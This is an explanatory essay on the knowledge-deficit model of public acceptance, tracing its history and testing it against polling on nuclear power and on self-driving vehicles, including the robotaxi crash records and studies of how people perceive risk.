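# The Knowledge-Deficit Model of Public Acceptance, Tested on Nuclear Power and Self-Driving Cars

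## What the knowledge-deficit model claims and where it came from

According to the knowledge-deficit model, people reject new technologies mainly because they do not understand them, and information will change their minds. Science communication researchers usually call it the "deficit model". Critics coined the name in the late 1980s, but the idea is older, and the dispute over nuclear power shaped much of it.

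A man's friends order a robotaxi, a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers. It arrives with nobody in the driver's seat, and he refuses to get in. One friend starts to explain how the sensors detect cyclists and how often such cars crash. Another asks why he objects. The first friend assumes that the man lacks some piece of knowledge, and this may be right, since he might think the sensors don't work in the dark. But he might drive a taxi for a living, or dislike trusting the company with his life, and then an explanation of the sensors won't address his objection. Anyone who wants to introduce a contested technology faces the same choice between explaining and asking, with many more people. They can do both, but what they should do if the explanation fails depends on why people objected.

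### Four claims

The deficit model combines four claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. The public knows little about science and technology.
2. People who know less are more hostile.
3. Teaching people makes them more favourable.
4. The favourable view is the correct one.

The claim that the public knows little is the easiest of these to check. Researchers ask a representative sample factual questions and count the right answers. But someone has to decide which facts matter and how many are enough, and a person who has never heard of a neutron may still know a good deal about how the local power company behaves.

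To test whether less informed people are more hostile, researchers need to measure knowledge and attitude in the same people and adjust for other differences between the informed and uninformed, such as education and sex. They often report the result as a standardised coefficient, which is the change in an attitude, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in knowledge. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) With a coefficient of 0.1, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a quiz tends to be a tenth of a standard deviation more favourable, a difference too small to notice in conversation. The size matters because, according to the deficit model, ignorance is the main cause of rejection. A small coefficient would show that knowledge matters somewhat, but it would be poor support for that claim.

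Even a strong link between knowledge and approval would not show that teaching people raises their approval. People who already like technology read about it, so their approval may be the reason they know more. The proper test is an experiment in which researchers give information to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves afterwards, preferably again some weeks later. A weak link would not disprove the claim either. If hardly anyone knows how a reactor works, knowledge barely varies, so a survey will find little link between knowledge and approval, even though a good lesson might raise everyone's approval.

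No survey or experiment can settle whether the favourable view is correct. Even if a course on reactors turned every opponent who took it into a supporter, the course might have been unfair, or the graduates might have judged badly. Accident rates and costs bear on whether the favourable view is correct, as do judgements about who should carry a risk, who gains from it and who gets to decide. A person can believe that the public is ignorant, that ignorance causes hostility and that teaching removes it, without concluding that supporters of nuclear power are right.

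### Kinds of knowledge, and two senses of "accept"

"Knowledge" can mean several things in these claims. Objective knowledge is what a person gets right on factual questions, while subjective knowledge is how much they believe they know, and the two can differ widely. Science literacy is general knowledge of scientific facts and methods, which researchers usually measure with a short quiz. Domain-specific knowledge is knowledge of the technology at issue, such as what happens in a reactor when the cooling fails, or what a self-driving car does when a police officer waves it through a red light. A retired biology teacher might do very well on a science literacy quiz and know neither. So finding that one kind of knowledge has no effect doesn't show that the other kinds have none.

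Acceptance is different from acceptability. Acceptance is willingness to use, support or tolerate a technology, and researchers can measure it by asking people or watching what they do. Acceptability is whether the technology deserves to be accepted on given terms, which is a judgement that a poll can't settle. A poor town may accept a radioactive waste store because it needs the jobs, on terms that no one should have offered it. The man on the pavement, by contrast, may be refusing an acceptable ride. Only one of the four claims, that the favourable view is correct, concerns acceptability.

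### Early surveys and the seven per cent

Efforts to measure public knowledge of science began in the United States, as the political scientist Jon Miller recounted in *Scientific Literacy* (1983). Educators had been testing schoolchildren for "the scientific attitude" since the 1930s. In 1957, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted the first national survey of adults with useful questions on both knowledge of science and attitudes to it. The survey was for the National Association of Science Writers, which wanted to know who read science news. Interviewers asked people what it means to study something scientifically, and Stephen Withey, who analysed the answers, judged that about 12 per cent had a reasonable understanding. He found the public appreciative, but with "considerable mistrust" under the surface. The National Science Board, which advises the US government,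 began its own series of attitude surveys in 1972.

Miller turned this material into a single number. He argued that science literacy has three parts: understanding how scientists investigate things, knowing basic terms, and being aware of policy questions that involve science. He then used a 1979 survey of 1,635 American adults to set a minimum for each part.

To pass the part about investigation, respondents had to give a passable definition of scientific study and recognise that astrology is not at all scientific. Nine per cent did both. For the part about terms, they rated their own understanding of radiation, DNA and GNP, and half passed. For the part about policy, they had to name at least six possible benefits or harms, out of a maximum of twelve, across food additives, nuclear power and space exploration, and 41 per cent did. Only 7 per cent passed all three parts, and even among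 people with graduate degrees, only about a quarter did.

The figure depends on the thresholds Miller chose. The part of his test about terms measured only how well respondents thought they understood them, since nobody checked whether those who felt sure about radiation were right. Most Americans failed the test as a whole, but some 68 per cent of respondents could give at least two benefits or harms of nuclear power, more than for food additives and twice as many as for space exploration.

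Miller worried about what such low scores meant for democracy, because states were holding referenda on nuclear power and other technical matters. In the 1950s, opponents of adding fluoride to drinking water had won a number of local votes. Miller attributed their success mainly to voters' lack of science literacy, reasoning that people who could not follow the argument preferred not to drink fluoridated water. This was a deficit explanation some years before the term existed, and he offered no data for it. In the same essay, he also warned against treating people who pay no attention to science policy as ignorant in general.

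### The Bodmer report and the Oxford scale

Britain's counterpart was the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985). People in the field call it the Bodmer report after Walter Bodmer, the geneticist who chaired the group that wrote it. The group argued that wider understanding of science would make the country richer, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. It had little evidence of how much the British knew about science, because nearly all the existing surveys asked about attitudes. It relied partly on written evidence, almost all of it from people who worked with science, and they all agreed that the public's understanding was inadequate.

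The report has a reputation as the founding text of the deficit model, but it did not endorse all four of the model's claims. Bodmer's group plainly believed that the public knew too little. It was more careful about whether knowledge shapes attitudes, and recommended research into whether people use what they understand when they form opinions on policy. It rejected the claim that informed people will reach the correct view. The group wrote that better understanding would improve decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because people decide better when they grasp the issue. It added that wider understanding would not automatically produce a consensus.

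On nuclear power, though, the group came much closer to the model, because it explained public attitudes partly by a gap in knowledge. It observed that people demand absolute safety from nuclear power stations but accept far lower standards on the roads. It acknowledged several reasons for this, including people's beliefs about the power of large organisations, but held that a major one was people's "mistaken impression" that science and technology can make things completely safe, and that ignorance of comparative risks strengthened this impression.

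The means of testing such explanations arrived in 1988. As Allum, Sturgis and colleagues recount in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Miller and a British team under John Durant put together a set of quiz questions that survey researchers have used, whole or in part, ever since. The set became known as the Oxford scale. The interviewer reads out a statement and the respondent answers "true", "false" or "don't know". Three of the statements are:

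- "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" (false).
- "The center of the earth is very hot" (true).
- "All radioactivity is man-made" (false).

The scale measures objective knowledge, which was an improvement on asking people how well they understood radiation. Allum and colleagues accept the criticism that too many of the items are easy, so the scale distinguishes poorly between people. They also accept that the items may not work the same way in every country, and that the answers are not correlated strongly enough to make a reliable score. They regard the scale as crude but good enough for comparing groups. Its unreliability makes the link between knowledge and attitudes look weaker than it is. The items also test general science literacy, a limit that statistics cannot correct. Knowing that the earth has a hot centre is very weak evidence that a respondent understands a reactor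 or a robotaxi.

### A name from the opposition

Brian Wynne, the sociologist who named the deficit model, dated its origin earlier than Miller's essay or Bodmer's report. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (Wynne, 2006), he wrote that scientists first stated the idea explicitly in the 1970s, as opposition to nuclear power grew. They began to separate "real" risk, which experts calculated, from "perceived" risk, which frightened the public. Researchers still use the term risk perception for a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, which may differ from statistical estimates. Experts at the time complained that people feared the routine emissions of nuclear plants more than cycling or driving, although the emissions were less dangerous, and opposed nuclear power because of this mistake. Wynne answered that the experts had counted only deaths from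 routine emissions and had left out waste, uranium mining and nuclear weapons, which were among the things people objected to.

Wynne and the other early critics took it for granted that the public lacks scientific knowledge. Wynne points out that scientists also lack it outside their own fields. But the critics rejected this lack of knowledge as an explanation of why people opposed nuclear power or pesticides.

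Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, tried to find out who had held the view that she had heard scholars criticise for some fifteen years. She found a 1993 footnote in which Wynne said he had first used the name in a draft paper for a workshop at Lancaster in May 1988. The workshop was part of a research programme on the public understanding of science that Britain's Economic and Social Research Council had set up after the Bodmer report. In 1990 the physicist John Ziman, speaking about the programme's results, said that "a simple deficit model" could not make sense of many of them. Ziman had been a member of Bodmer's group, and in the same talk he urged scientists to combat the public's "extreme ignorance" of elementary facts. The criticism came from inside the movement to improve public understanding as well as from outside it.

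Nerlich could not find any study from the 1980s showing that scientists believed what the model attributes to them. She saw no contempt for the public in the Bodmer report and no clear endorsement of the model. She also noticed that when Wynne and Robin Millar set out the deficit view in 1988, they referred to the Bodmer report but then quoted J. H. Fremlin, who had written in a book on the risks of power production that people worried too much about energy because of "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation" from the media. Some of Nerlich's readers went further and called the model a straw man. Others replied that one should look at how scientists behave, since few would ever say they subscribed to it.

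Nerlich makes a good case that the critics attributed the model to scientists in general on thin evidence, and her reading of the Bodmer report is fair to most of its text. But the critics assembled the model from claims that different people did hold, with different degrees of caution. Fremlin explicitly explained worry about energy by ignorance, Miller explained the fluoride votes the same way, and Bodmer's group attributed the public's demands on nuclear safety largely to ignorance. None of them set out all four claims as a doctrine, which is a reason to test the claims one at a time.

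The model's origins also affected later research. Martin Bauer, a member of the 1987–1990 programme whom Nerlich quotes, remembered that some of its researchers barely spoke to each other, and that they were divided between those who used numbers and those who used interviews and observation. The book that summed up the programme in 1996 left out its three numerical projects, including the survey of British adults, even though an overview of the survey work, published in *Nature* in 1989, had tentatively reported that better-informed people tended to be more positive about science. According to Allum and colleagues, the lasting result was that scholars came to associate surveys with the deficit model and case studies, such as Wynne's of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, with its critics. But survey results can contradict the model as easily as they can support it.

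### The turn to dialogue

In 2000, after the British scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease, a House of Lords committee on science and society backed the critics. Durant and Wynne had both advised its inquiry. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, summarized its conclusions for the House in February 2001. The committee had found that the public enjoyed science and valued its benefits, but that there was a "crisis of trust" in what scientists said. It thought experts often misunderstood the reasons for this distrust. When officials treat a public question as purely scientific, people may resent it, and the officials then mistake their resentment for hostility to science. The committee wanted scientists to listen to the public as well as inform it.

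The reception was mostly warm. At a Foundation for Science and Technology meeting in June 2000, the biologist Lewis Wolpert supported the general direction but called the proposals for dialogue woefully unfocused, asking "dialogue with whom about what?" In October, the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust, a large research charity, published *Science and the Public* (2000). In the foreword, the science minister and the Trust's director wrote that most of those concerned thought the deficit model "less relevant today".

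The model's central idea outlived the announcement. In the same Lords debate Robert Winston, the fertility scientist who chaired the parent committee, said that people's objections to science are "often greater than they are once the issues are clearly explained", and that scientists needed to explain much more. This is the claim about teaching, and Winston made it while praising the report. Wynne came to see this as the general pattern, in which institutions stopped saying that people lacked facts and said instead that they lacked trust, did not realise that science cannot offer certainty, or had not heard enough about the benefits. He counts all of these as deficit models because each blames the public rather than the institutions. The point is shrewd, but it stretches the term, because lack of trust and lack of knowledge are different things, and evidence about one is not evidence about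 the other. Surveys and experiments can test the model in its narrower sense, which concerns knowledge.

Public engagement replaced the deficit model in official language. The term means any organised two-way exchange between the public and those who develop or govern a technology. One form is deliberation, in which citizens receive evidence, question specialists and discuss before giving a view. Organisers usually face an information imbalance, because developers, operators or officials know much more than the people their decisions affect. One can want to reduce that imbalance without accepting the deficit model, because people are entitled to know what others are deciding for them. Many people also want to be told more. The Royal Society, which returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026, cites a 2025 British survey in which three-fifths of respondents felt they heard too little about science.

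### Why nuclear power and self-driving vehicles

Scientists developed the deficit model to explain opposition to nuclear reactors. Nuclear power has been controversial for some seventy years, with several serious accidents and a long record of polls, and the public has had time to form opinions. If ignorance drives rejection of any technology, the effect should be visible here. But attitudes to nuclear power are now also bound up with politics, weapons and memories of particular disasters, which makes the effect of knowledge hard to isolate.

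Self-driving vehicles provide a newer test of the model. Companies are putting them on the streets now, decades after critics named the model, and many people have to form an opinion of them without ever having used one. Researchers can track those opinions as they form, and can sometimes survey the same people before and after a ride.

Researchers have to make sure that respondents mean the same thing by "self-driving". A self-driving vehicle does all the driving itself, at least in some places or conditions, with no human watching the road. Driver assistance covers systems that steer or brake while a human remains responsible for driving. A man whose car keeps itself in lane on the motorway may tell an interviewer that he knows self-driving cars well when he is thinking of driver assistance. He then has high subjective knowledge but poor domain-specific knowledge, and his answer about trust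 concerns a car that he is still responsible for driving.

Acceptance also means something different in each case. People living near a reactor cannot individually opt out of it, so accepting nuclear power mostly means supporting or tolerating a collective decision. People can decline to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians and cyclists still have to share the street with it.

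## The case that lack of knowledge drives rejection

A woman wants to get home from a party by whichever means is least likely to hurt anyone. She believes that robotaxis crash more often than human drivers, so she calls an ordinary taxi. If she is wrong about the crashes, a friend who corrects her will change her choice without changing her values or her opinion of the company. People who hold the deficit model think that much of the public's resistance to new technology is like this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

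1. Many people hold false beliefs about the technology that anyone could check.
2. Those beliefs bear on whether to accept it, given what the same people care about.
3. The errors mostly make the technology look worse than it is.
4. So if people learned the facts, more of them would accept it.

The argument concerns knowledge of the specific technology, so a poor score on the Oxford scale, which measures general scientific knowledge, is irrelevant. It doesn't assume that opponents are stupid or that every objection is a mistake. But it does require that false beliefs cause the rejection. If someone with false beliefs about self-driving cars rejects them only because she likes talking to taxi drivers, the argument doesn't apply to her.

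### Errors about nuclear power

Many Americans are plainly wrong about nuclear power's carbon emissions. Mining uranium and building a plant release some carbon dioxide, but a reactor burns no fuel in the ordinary sense, and total emissions per unit of electricity are about as low as for wind. In late summer 2024, the market research firm Savanta polled 23,796 adults in 23 American states and found that 43 per cent thought nuclear energy causes moderate or high carbon emissions, while 37 per cent thought it causes low emissions or none. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), an article on the American Nuclear Society's news site, reports these figures.

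Bisconti Research, a pollster for the nuclear industry, tested a national sample of Americans in 2024. Only 18 per cent knew that nuclear energy emits little or no air pollution, and the same proportion knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, monitors every plant daily. Asked which of four sources exposes a person to the least radiation, 17 per cent correctly chose nuclear energy. Random guessing would have produced 25 per cent, so unless many people declined to answer, this is good evidence that errors about radiation tend towards fear.

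These errors also concern things people say they care about. In Bisconti's 2025 survey, 61 per cent called clean air extremely important in how the country makes electricity. A person who wants clean air and thinks reactors pollute it has a reason to oppose them, and correcting that belief removes the reason. The correction won't persuade everyone. Savanta found that people sceptical of climate action favoured nuclear energy by a wide margin, and low carbon emissions are unlikely to be their main reason.

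Defenders of nuclear power often mention another mistake, the belief that a reactor could explode like an atomic bomb. It could not, because an ordinary power reactor uses uranium that is typically less than 5 per cent fissile, and a uranium bomb needs around 90 per cent. But it is easier to assume that this belief is common than to count the people who hold it, so the case is stronger if it rests on the emissions and radiation figures. Some people mention weapons without making this mistake, because they worry that a civil nuclear programme can help a government build a bomb. This was one of the objections that Wynne accused the experts of leaving out.

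One difficulty with the polling evidence is that the choice of quiz questions affects whether people's errors look pessimistic or optimistic. The correct answers to Bisconti's questions on pollution, radiation and inspection all favour nuclear power, so anyone who gets them wrong will look too pessimistic. A pollster who asked how far new plants run over budget might find people too optimistic.

The other is that support was high while knowledge was low. In 2024, the year most respondents failed the test, 77 per cent of Bisconti's sample favoured nuclear energy, and the same share did in May 2026. Ignorance doesn't stop people from approving, but Bisconti argues that it keeps their approval weak. Only 15 per cent of respondents in 2025 felt very well informed, and the firm thinks this is one reason so many take middle positions. Savanta's results are consistent with this, since 40 per cent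 supported nuclear energy, 27 per cent opposed it and a third did neither. The deficit account may therefore be more plausible for the undecided than for committed opponents. However, the 15 per cent figure measures subjective knowledge, which Bisconti considers important whether or not people are right about how much they know, and a campaign could make people feel informed without correcting any of their errors.

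### Errors about self-driving vehicles

Many people misunderstand the term "self-driving vehicle". The market research firm J.D. Power (2021) asked American consumers which of seven descriptions defined a fully automated, self-driving vehicle. Two were correct, and 37 per cent of respondents picked one of them. Another 55 per cent picked a description of driver assistance.

However, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022) summarises surveys from 2018 to 2020 in which nearly 70 per cent of respondents rated their understanding of the levels of automation as very good or excellent. The two organisations asked different people different questions, but the gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew is so wide that many of the confident respondents must have been mistaken. This makes them harder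 to inform, since people who think they already understand have little reason to listen. Light and colleagues found similar overconfidence among the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus on several controversial subjects.

Confusing driver assistance with full self-driving can lead to fear. If a driver trusts a lane-keeping system too much and hits a parked lorry, someone who can't tell the two technologies apart will count the crash against both. But the confusion can also lead to too much trust. In early 2020, according to Transport Topics' *Americans Still Skeptical of Self-Driving Cars, Poll Shows*, a fifth of 1,200 American adults believed they could already own a completely driverless vehicle. Anyone who believes their own car is driverless is in danger, and ought to become more wary on learning the truth. So misconceptions about self-driving cars lean less clearly towards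 fear than those about nuclear power.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), an American coalition of companies and non-profit groups, produced the 2020 poll. Some 48 per cent of respondents said they would never get into a self-driving taxi. PAVE's *Americans wary of AVs* concluded that this mistrust seemed "rooted in a lack of knowledge" and of exposure, rather than in particular incidents such as the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona. It noted that most respondents thought education and experience would increase their trust. An article in ITS Digest, a transport technology site, made the same case from another question in the poll. On a scale from −100 to 100, respondents gave the term "driverless car" an average of −13 and "autonomous vehicle" −3, which suggests unfamiliarity more than dread. But an average can also be near zero because strongly positive and strongly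 negative scores cancel out, and unfamiliarity alone may not explain why so many respondents said "never".

More recent figures are harder for the deficit account to explain. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of American consumers could correctly identify full automation, up from 43 per cent two years earlier, but that confidence had not risen. A defender of the account can reply that people may know what a self-driving vehicle is without knowing how often it crashes, and that the crash record is the fact most likely to change their minds.

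### The crash record

The most detailed record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, regardless of who was at fault, and compares the rate with an estimate for human drivers.

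| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. Three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected. Waymo also had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

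The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on non-freeway streets in the same areas. Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police crash reports and official mileage figures. They weighted it towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. They could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

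"Everyone" includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. The figures therefore compare Waymo with driving as it is, which is what matters to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. They are less useful to a careful, sober driver with a new car. Waymo points to a study that partly fills this gap, which the reinsurer Swiss Re did in collaboration with the company. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

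Waymo produced this record about its own product. Its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data, but an independent check is still useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS took the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government between 2021 and 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly what Waymo later reported over many more miles.

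The results varied by city. The institute found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the vehicles were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Still, there is solid evidence that, where Waymo operates, its vehicles injure people far less often than human drivers do.

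Few people seem to know this. FOX 4's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* reported a poll in which 36 per cent of people in Austin, 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston considered self-driving vehicles safe. Hardly anyone can judge from experience, since only 5 per cent of American adults had ever ridden in a driverless car in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

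This looks like the ignorance that the deficit model describes, but the Texans answered a question about self-driving vehicles in general, and the good record belongs to one company, Waymo. Other operators must report their crashes but not how many miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In the same poll, which an advocacy group had commissioned, about 80 per cent of respondents said that they were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. A Texan who knew Waymo's figures could still reasonably refuse to call the whole technology safe. Public education cannot supply some of the missing knowledge, because companies have not published it.

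### Knowledge as one cause among several

Researchers are most willing to defend a more modest version of the deficit account. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, objected to the split between survey researchers and the model's critics, and used survey data to test hypotheses from both sides together. The critics' contextualist view is that people judge science partly by what they know about the institutions behind it, including who controls and pays for it.

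The results pointed to "the clear importance of knowledge as a determinant of attitudes". They also showed that what people know about science interacts with what they know about how society governs it, so the effect of each kind of knowledge depends on how much they have of the other. In an invented example, two neighbours of a nuclear power station both learn that a thick concrete building surrounds the reactor, but only one knows who inspects the concrete and what happens when it fails an inspection. The same fact may affect their attitudes differently, and a leaflet that only described the concrete would leave out the knowledge of governance that one of them lacks.

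Sturgis and Allum used a survey, which cannot show that the knowledge came before the attitudes, so "determinant" is too strong a word. A later meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues found that the link between knowledge and attitudes is positive but small, so "clear" should not be read as "large". The weaker claim that knowledge is one influence on attitudes among others still stands, and few critics need to deny it.

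Some critics of the model became uneasy about saying that scientists know more than other people. Steve Miller, a planetary scientist who also wrote about science communication, warned against this in 2001. He argued that the gap in knowledge would remain even if the deficit model were abandoned. Governments and companies pay researchers a great deal to find things out, and something would have gone badly wrong if the researchers knew no more than anyone else. He also thought that people pick up the knowledge they need for a task and then let it go, so a quiz will always make them look more helpless than they are. Both points seem right, but neither shows that ignorance causes opposition.

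### Who acts on the account

PAVE is probably the clearest example of an organisation built on the deficit account. It launched in January 2019 with plans to hold public demonstrations, run workshops for officials and supply teaching materials to car sales staff, according to ITS Digest's *PAVE Coalition Launches Automated Vehicle Education Campaign* (2019). Its members include carmakers, technology firms, insurers, safety organisations and groups for disabled people. PAVE describes itself as "a bet on the power of knowledge", and expects that the technology is far more likely to reach its potential if the public knows the facts.

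PAVE's first co-chairs, Kelly Nantel of the National Safety Council and Brad Stertz of Audi, answered early critics in an opinion piece, *PAVE Explains Its Mission To Demystify Autonomous Vehicles*. They denied that the coalition was a marketing tool or a lobby, admitted that the industry had made claims that did not hold up, and promised to listen and to combat both "unjustified hype and unreasonable fear". The commitment to fight hype distinguishes PAVE's work from advertising, because explaining what driver assistance can't do may well lower some people's trust. But PAVE's members already believe in the technology's benefits, and they expect the facts to persuade others. Campaigners who expect this will tend to treat informed rejection as a sign that people need more education.

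The British version, PAVE UK, has closer ties to the state. Two government departments helped found it in 2024 with the University of Warwick. According to the University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026), it has reached more than 20,000 people, some through a virtual-reality ride, and in May 2026 the three companies became its first industry members. Wayve and Uber planned to put self-driving vehicles on London's streets that year.

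PAVE UK says it wants to build acceptance through education. It also hopes to develop "a correct user attitude", which may be less troubling than it sounds, since a passenger who knows the vehicle's limits is safer in it. But when it published a draft charter in June 2026, it said that companies must earn trust through safe operation, openness and work with local communities (University of Warwick, *Charter on responsible introduction of self-driving released*, 2026). If that is right, people's distrust depends partly on how companies behave, and information alone won't remove it.

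Sources less committed to the deficit model sometimes also assume that knowledge will bring acceptance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) introduced the insurance institute's results as a key milestone for earning public trust, although the institute had studied crashes, not opinions. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues list "scarce familiarity", "technology resistance" and "cultural prejudices" among the obstacles to self-driving vehicles, though most of their review concerns faults in the technology itself. They also report that San Franciscans reacted strongly against robotaxis that blocked traffic and had accidents, so those residents were objecting to something they had seen.

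*Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on self-driving vehicles in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, describes the dominant model of engagement as one in which awareness leads to acceptance and then to adoption. It criticizes that model, but PAVE still lists the paper on its website.

### Why scientists keep returning to it

Scholars have criticised the deficit model for more than thirty years, but many scientists still hold it. Choi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions*, gather several explanations from earlier work, including Simis and colleagues (2016). Science communication began as one-way transmission, and its practitioners judged success by whether the information reached its audience. Few scientists receive any training in communication. Many see themselves as rational and the public as a different group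 that lacks something. Some also have little respect for social science, the field that produced the evidence against the model. Scientists who respect social science more are less likely to hold the model.

In the philosophical essay *Why Does the Idea of a Public Deficit Always Return?* (2016), Gitte Meyer argues that the idea persists because scientists have treated communication as teaching since the seventeenth century, when Thomas Sprat, the first historian of the Royal Society, wrote of a war against "Ignorance, and False Opinions". Teachers have to assume that their pupils lack knowledge, and nobody minds this in a classroom. It becomes a problem when scientists carry the assumption into politics, because a citizen who disagrees about a power station then looks like a pupil who hasn't understood the lesson. Meyer argues that even the turn to dialogue changed little, because organisers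 adopted it as a better way to teach.

Meyer explains well why the idea survives criticism. But people can believe something out of habit or vanity and still be right, and we can't learn from the history of the Royal Society why anyone today opposes a reactor. The model may also persist for the simpler reason that it fits what scientists see. They spend their working lives correcting errors, including their own, and they meet members of the public who really are mistaken about radiation.

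Believing the deficit model seems to affect how scientists deal with the public. Choi and colleagues surveyed 416 scientists at American universities about how they would respond to misinformation. Those who did more public communication were more willing to correct misinformation, partly because they worried about it more. But among scientists who saw the public as deficient, that worry was less likely to make them intend to build relationships and talk with people. The survey recorded what scientists said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

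## The case that feelings about risk, values and trust matter more

Suppose the woman leaving the party learns how rarely robotaxis injure anyone, believes the figures and still calls an ordinary taxi, because an empty driver's seat frightens her. The deficit model can't explain her choice, since she has the facts right. Many psychologists who study risk think a lot of people are like her. In their view, people judge a technology by how it makes them feel, whether it fits their idea of how society should work, and whether they trust those who run it. These feelings, values and trust also affect which facts people believe and how much weight they give them.

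Different researchers worked on feelings, values and trust, however, and their theories sometimes make opposite predictions.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, eminent physicists assured Americans that nuclear power was safer than coal, but much of the public kept opposing it. To find out why, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and a group of risk experts to rate the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies, including smoking, skiing and vaccination. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

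The students and League members considered nuclear power the riskiest item on the list, but when Slovic's team asked them how many Americans each item would kill in an ordinary year, their figure for nuclear power was the lowest. So they didn't rank it riskiest because they overestimated those deaths, as the deficit model would suggest. They must have meant something by "risk" other than the number of deaths in an ordinary year.

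To find out what, the team had people rate each hazard on qualities such as how new it is and whether those exposed to it chose to be. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that reduces overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, produced two main ones. Slovic described them in a review, *Perception of risk* (1987):

- Dread risk is high when people feel they cannot control a hazard, did not choose it, and think that it could kill many people at once.
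- Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, when people cannot see it, when its harm comes late, and when they think science does not understand it well.

Caffeine scored fairly high on unknown risk, but hardly anyone dreaded it. Handguns scored high on dread but low on unknown risk. Nuclear power was at or near the worst end of almost every scale. Dread was the more important dimension. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. When researchers repeated the original survey with Americans almost forty years later, the order of the risks had barely changed, and dread mattered even more.

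These results explain why people in general fear reactors more than bicycles. They are less useful for explaining why one neighbour opposes a reactor and another doesn't, because the analysis compares hazards by their average ratings and doesn't compare individuals. People may also call a technology dreadful because they already think it is dangerous.

Slovic and his colleagues later proposed the affect heuristic, in which people use a single good or bad feeling about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a pattern that this would explain. Across several technologies, including nuclear energy and genetically modified food, the more useful people consider something, the safer they think it is, though there is no general reason why useful things should be safe. In an experiment published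 in 2000, students who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risk, although the passage did not mention risk.

Self-driving vehicles fit this scheme less neatly than reactors do. They are new, and a passenger can't see why the car has braked, so they should score high on unknown risk. The passenger also gives up control, which adds to dread. But one crash kills a few people at most, and anyone who dislikes robotaxis can decline to ride in one. A software fault or a hacker, however, might affect a whole fleet. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, participants rated their fear of these vehicles at 5.5 on a nine-point scale and their excitement at 5.4. Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out of the risk from self-driving vehicles, but they already face a risk they didn't choose from human drivers.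 According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a survey by Hulse and colleagues found that they viewed self-driving vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

### How safe people want self-driving vehicles to be

If feelings and trust matter independently of the facts, people should hold self-driving cars to a stricter safety standard than human drivers, even when told the two are equally safe. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured how much stricter by randomly assigning 499 people in China to consider either human-driven or self-driving traffic. Each group judged whether various yearly death rates were acceptable, from one person in 1,000 to one in 10 million. The researchers compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept, and concluded that people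 wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared them with the same Chinese participants. The ratio was 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries in South Korea, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China.

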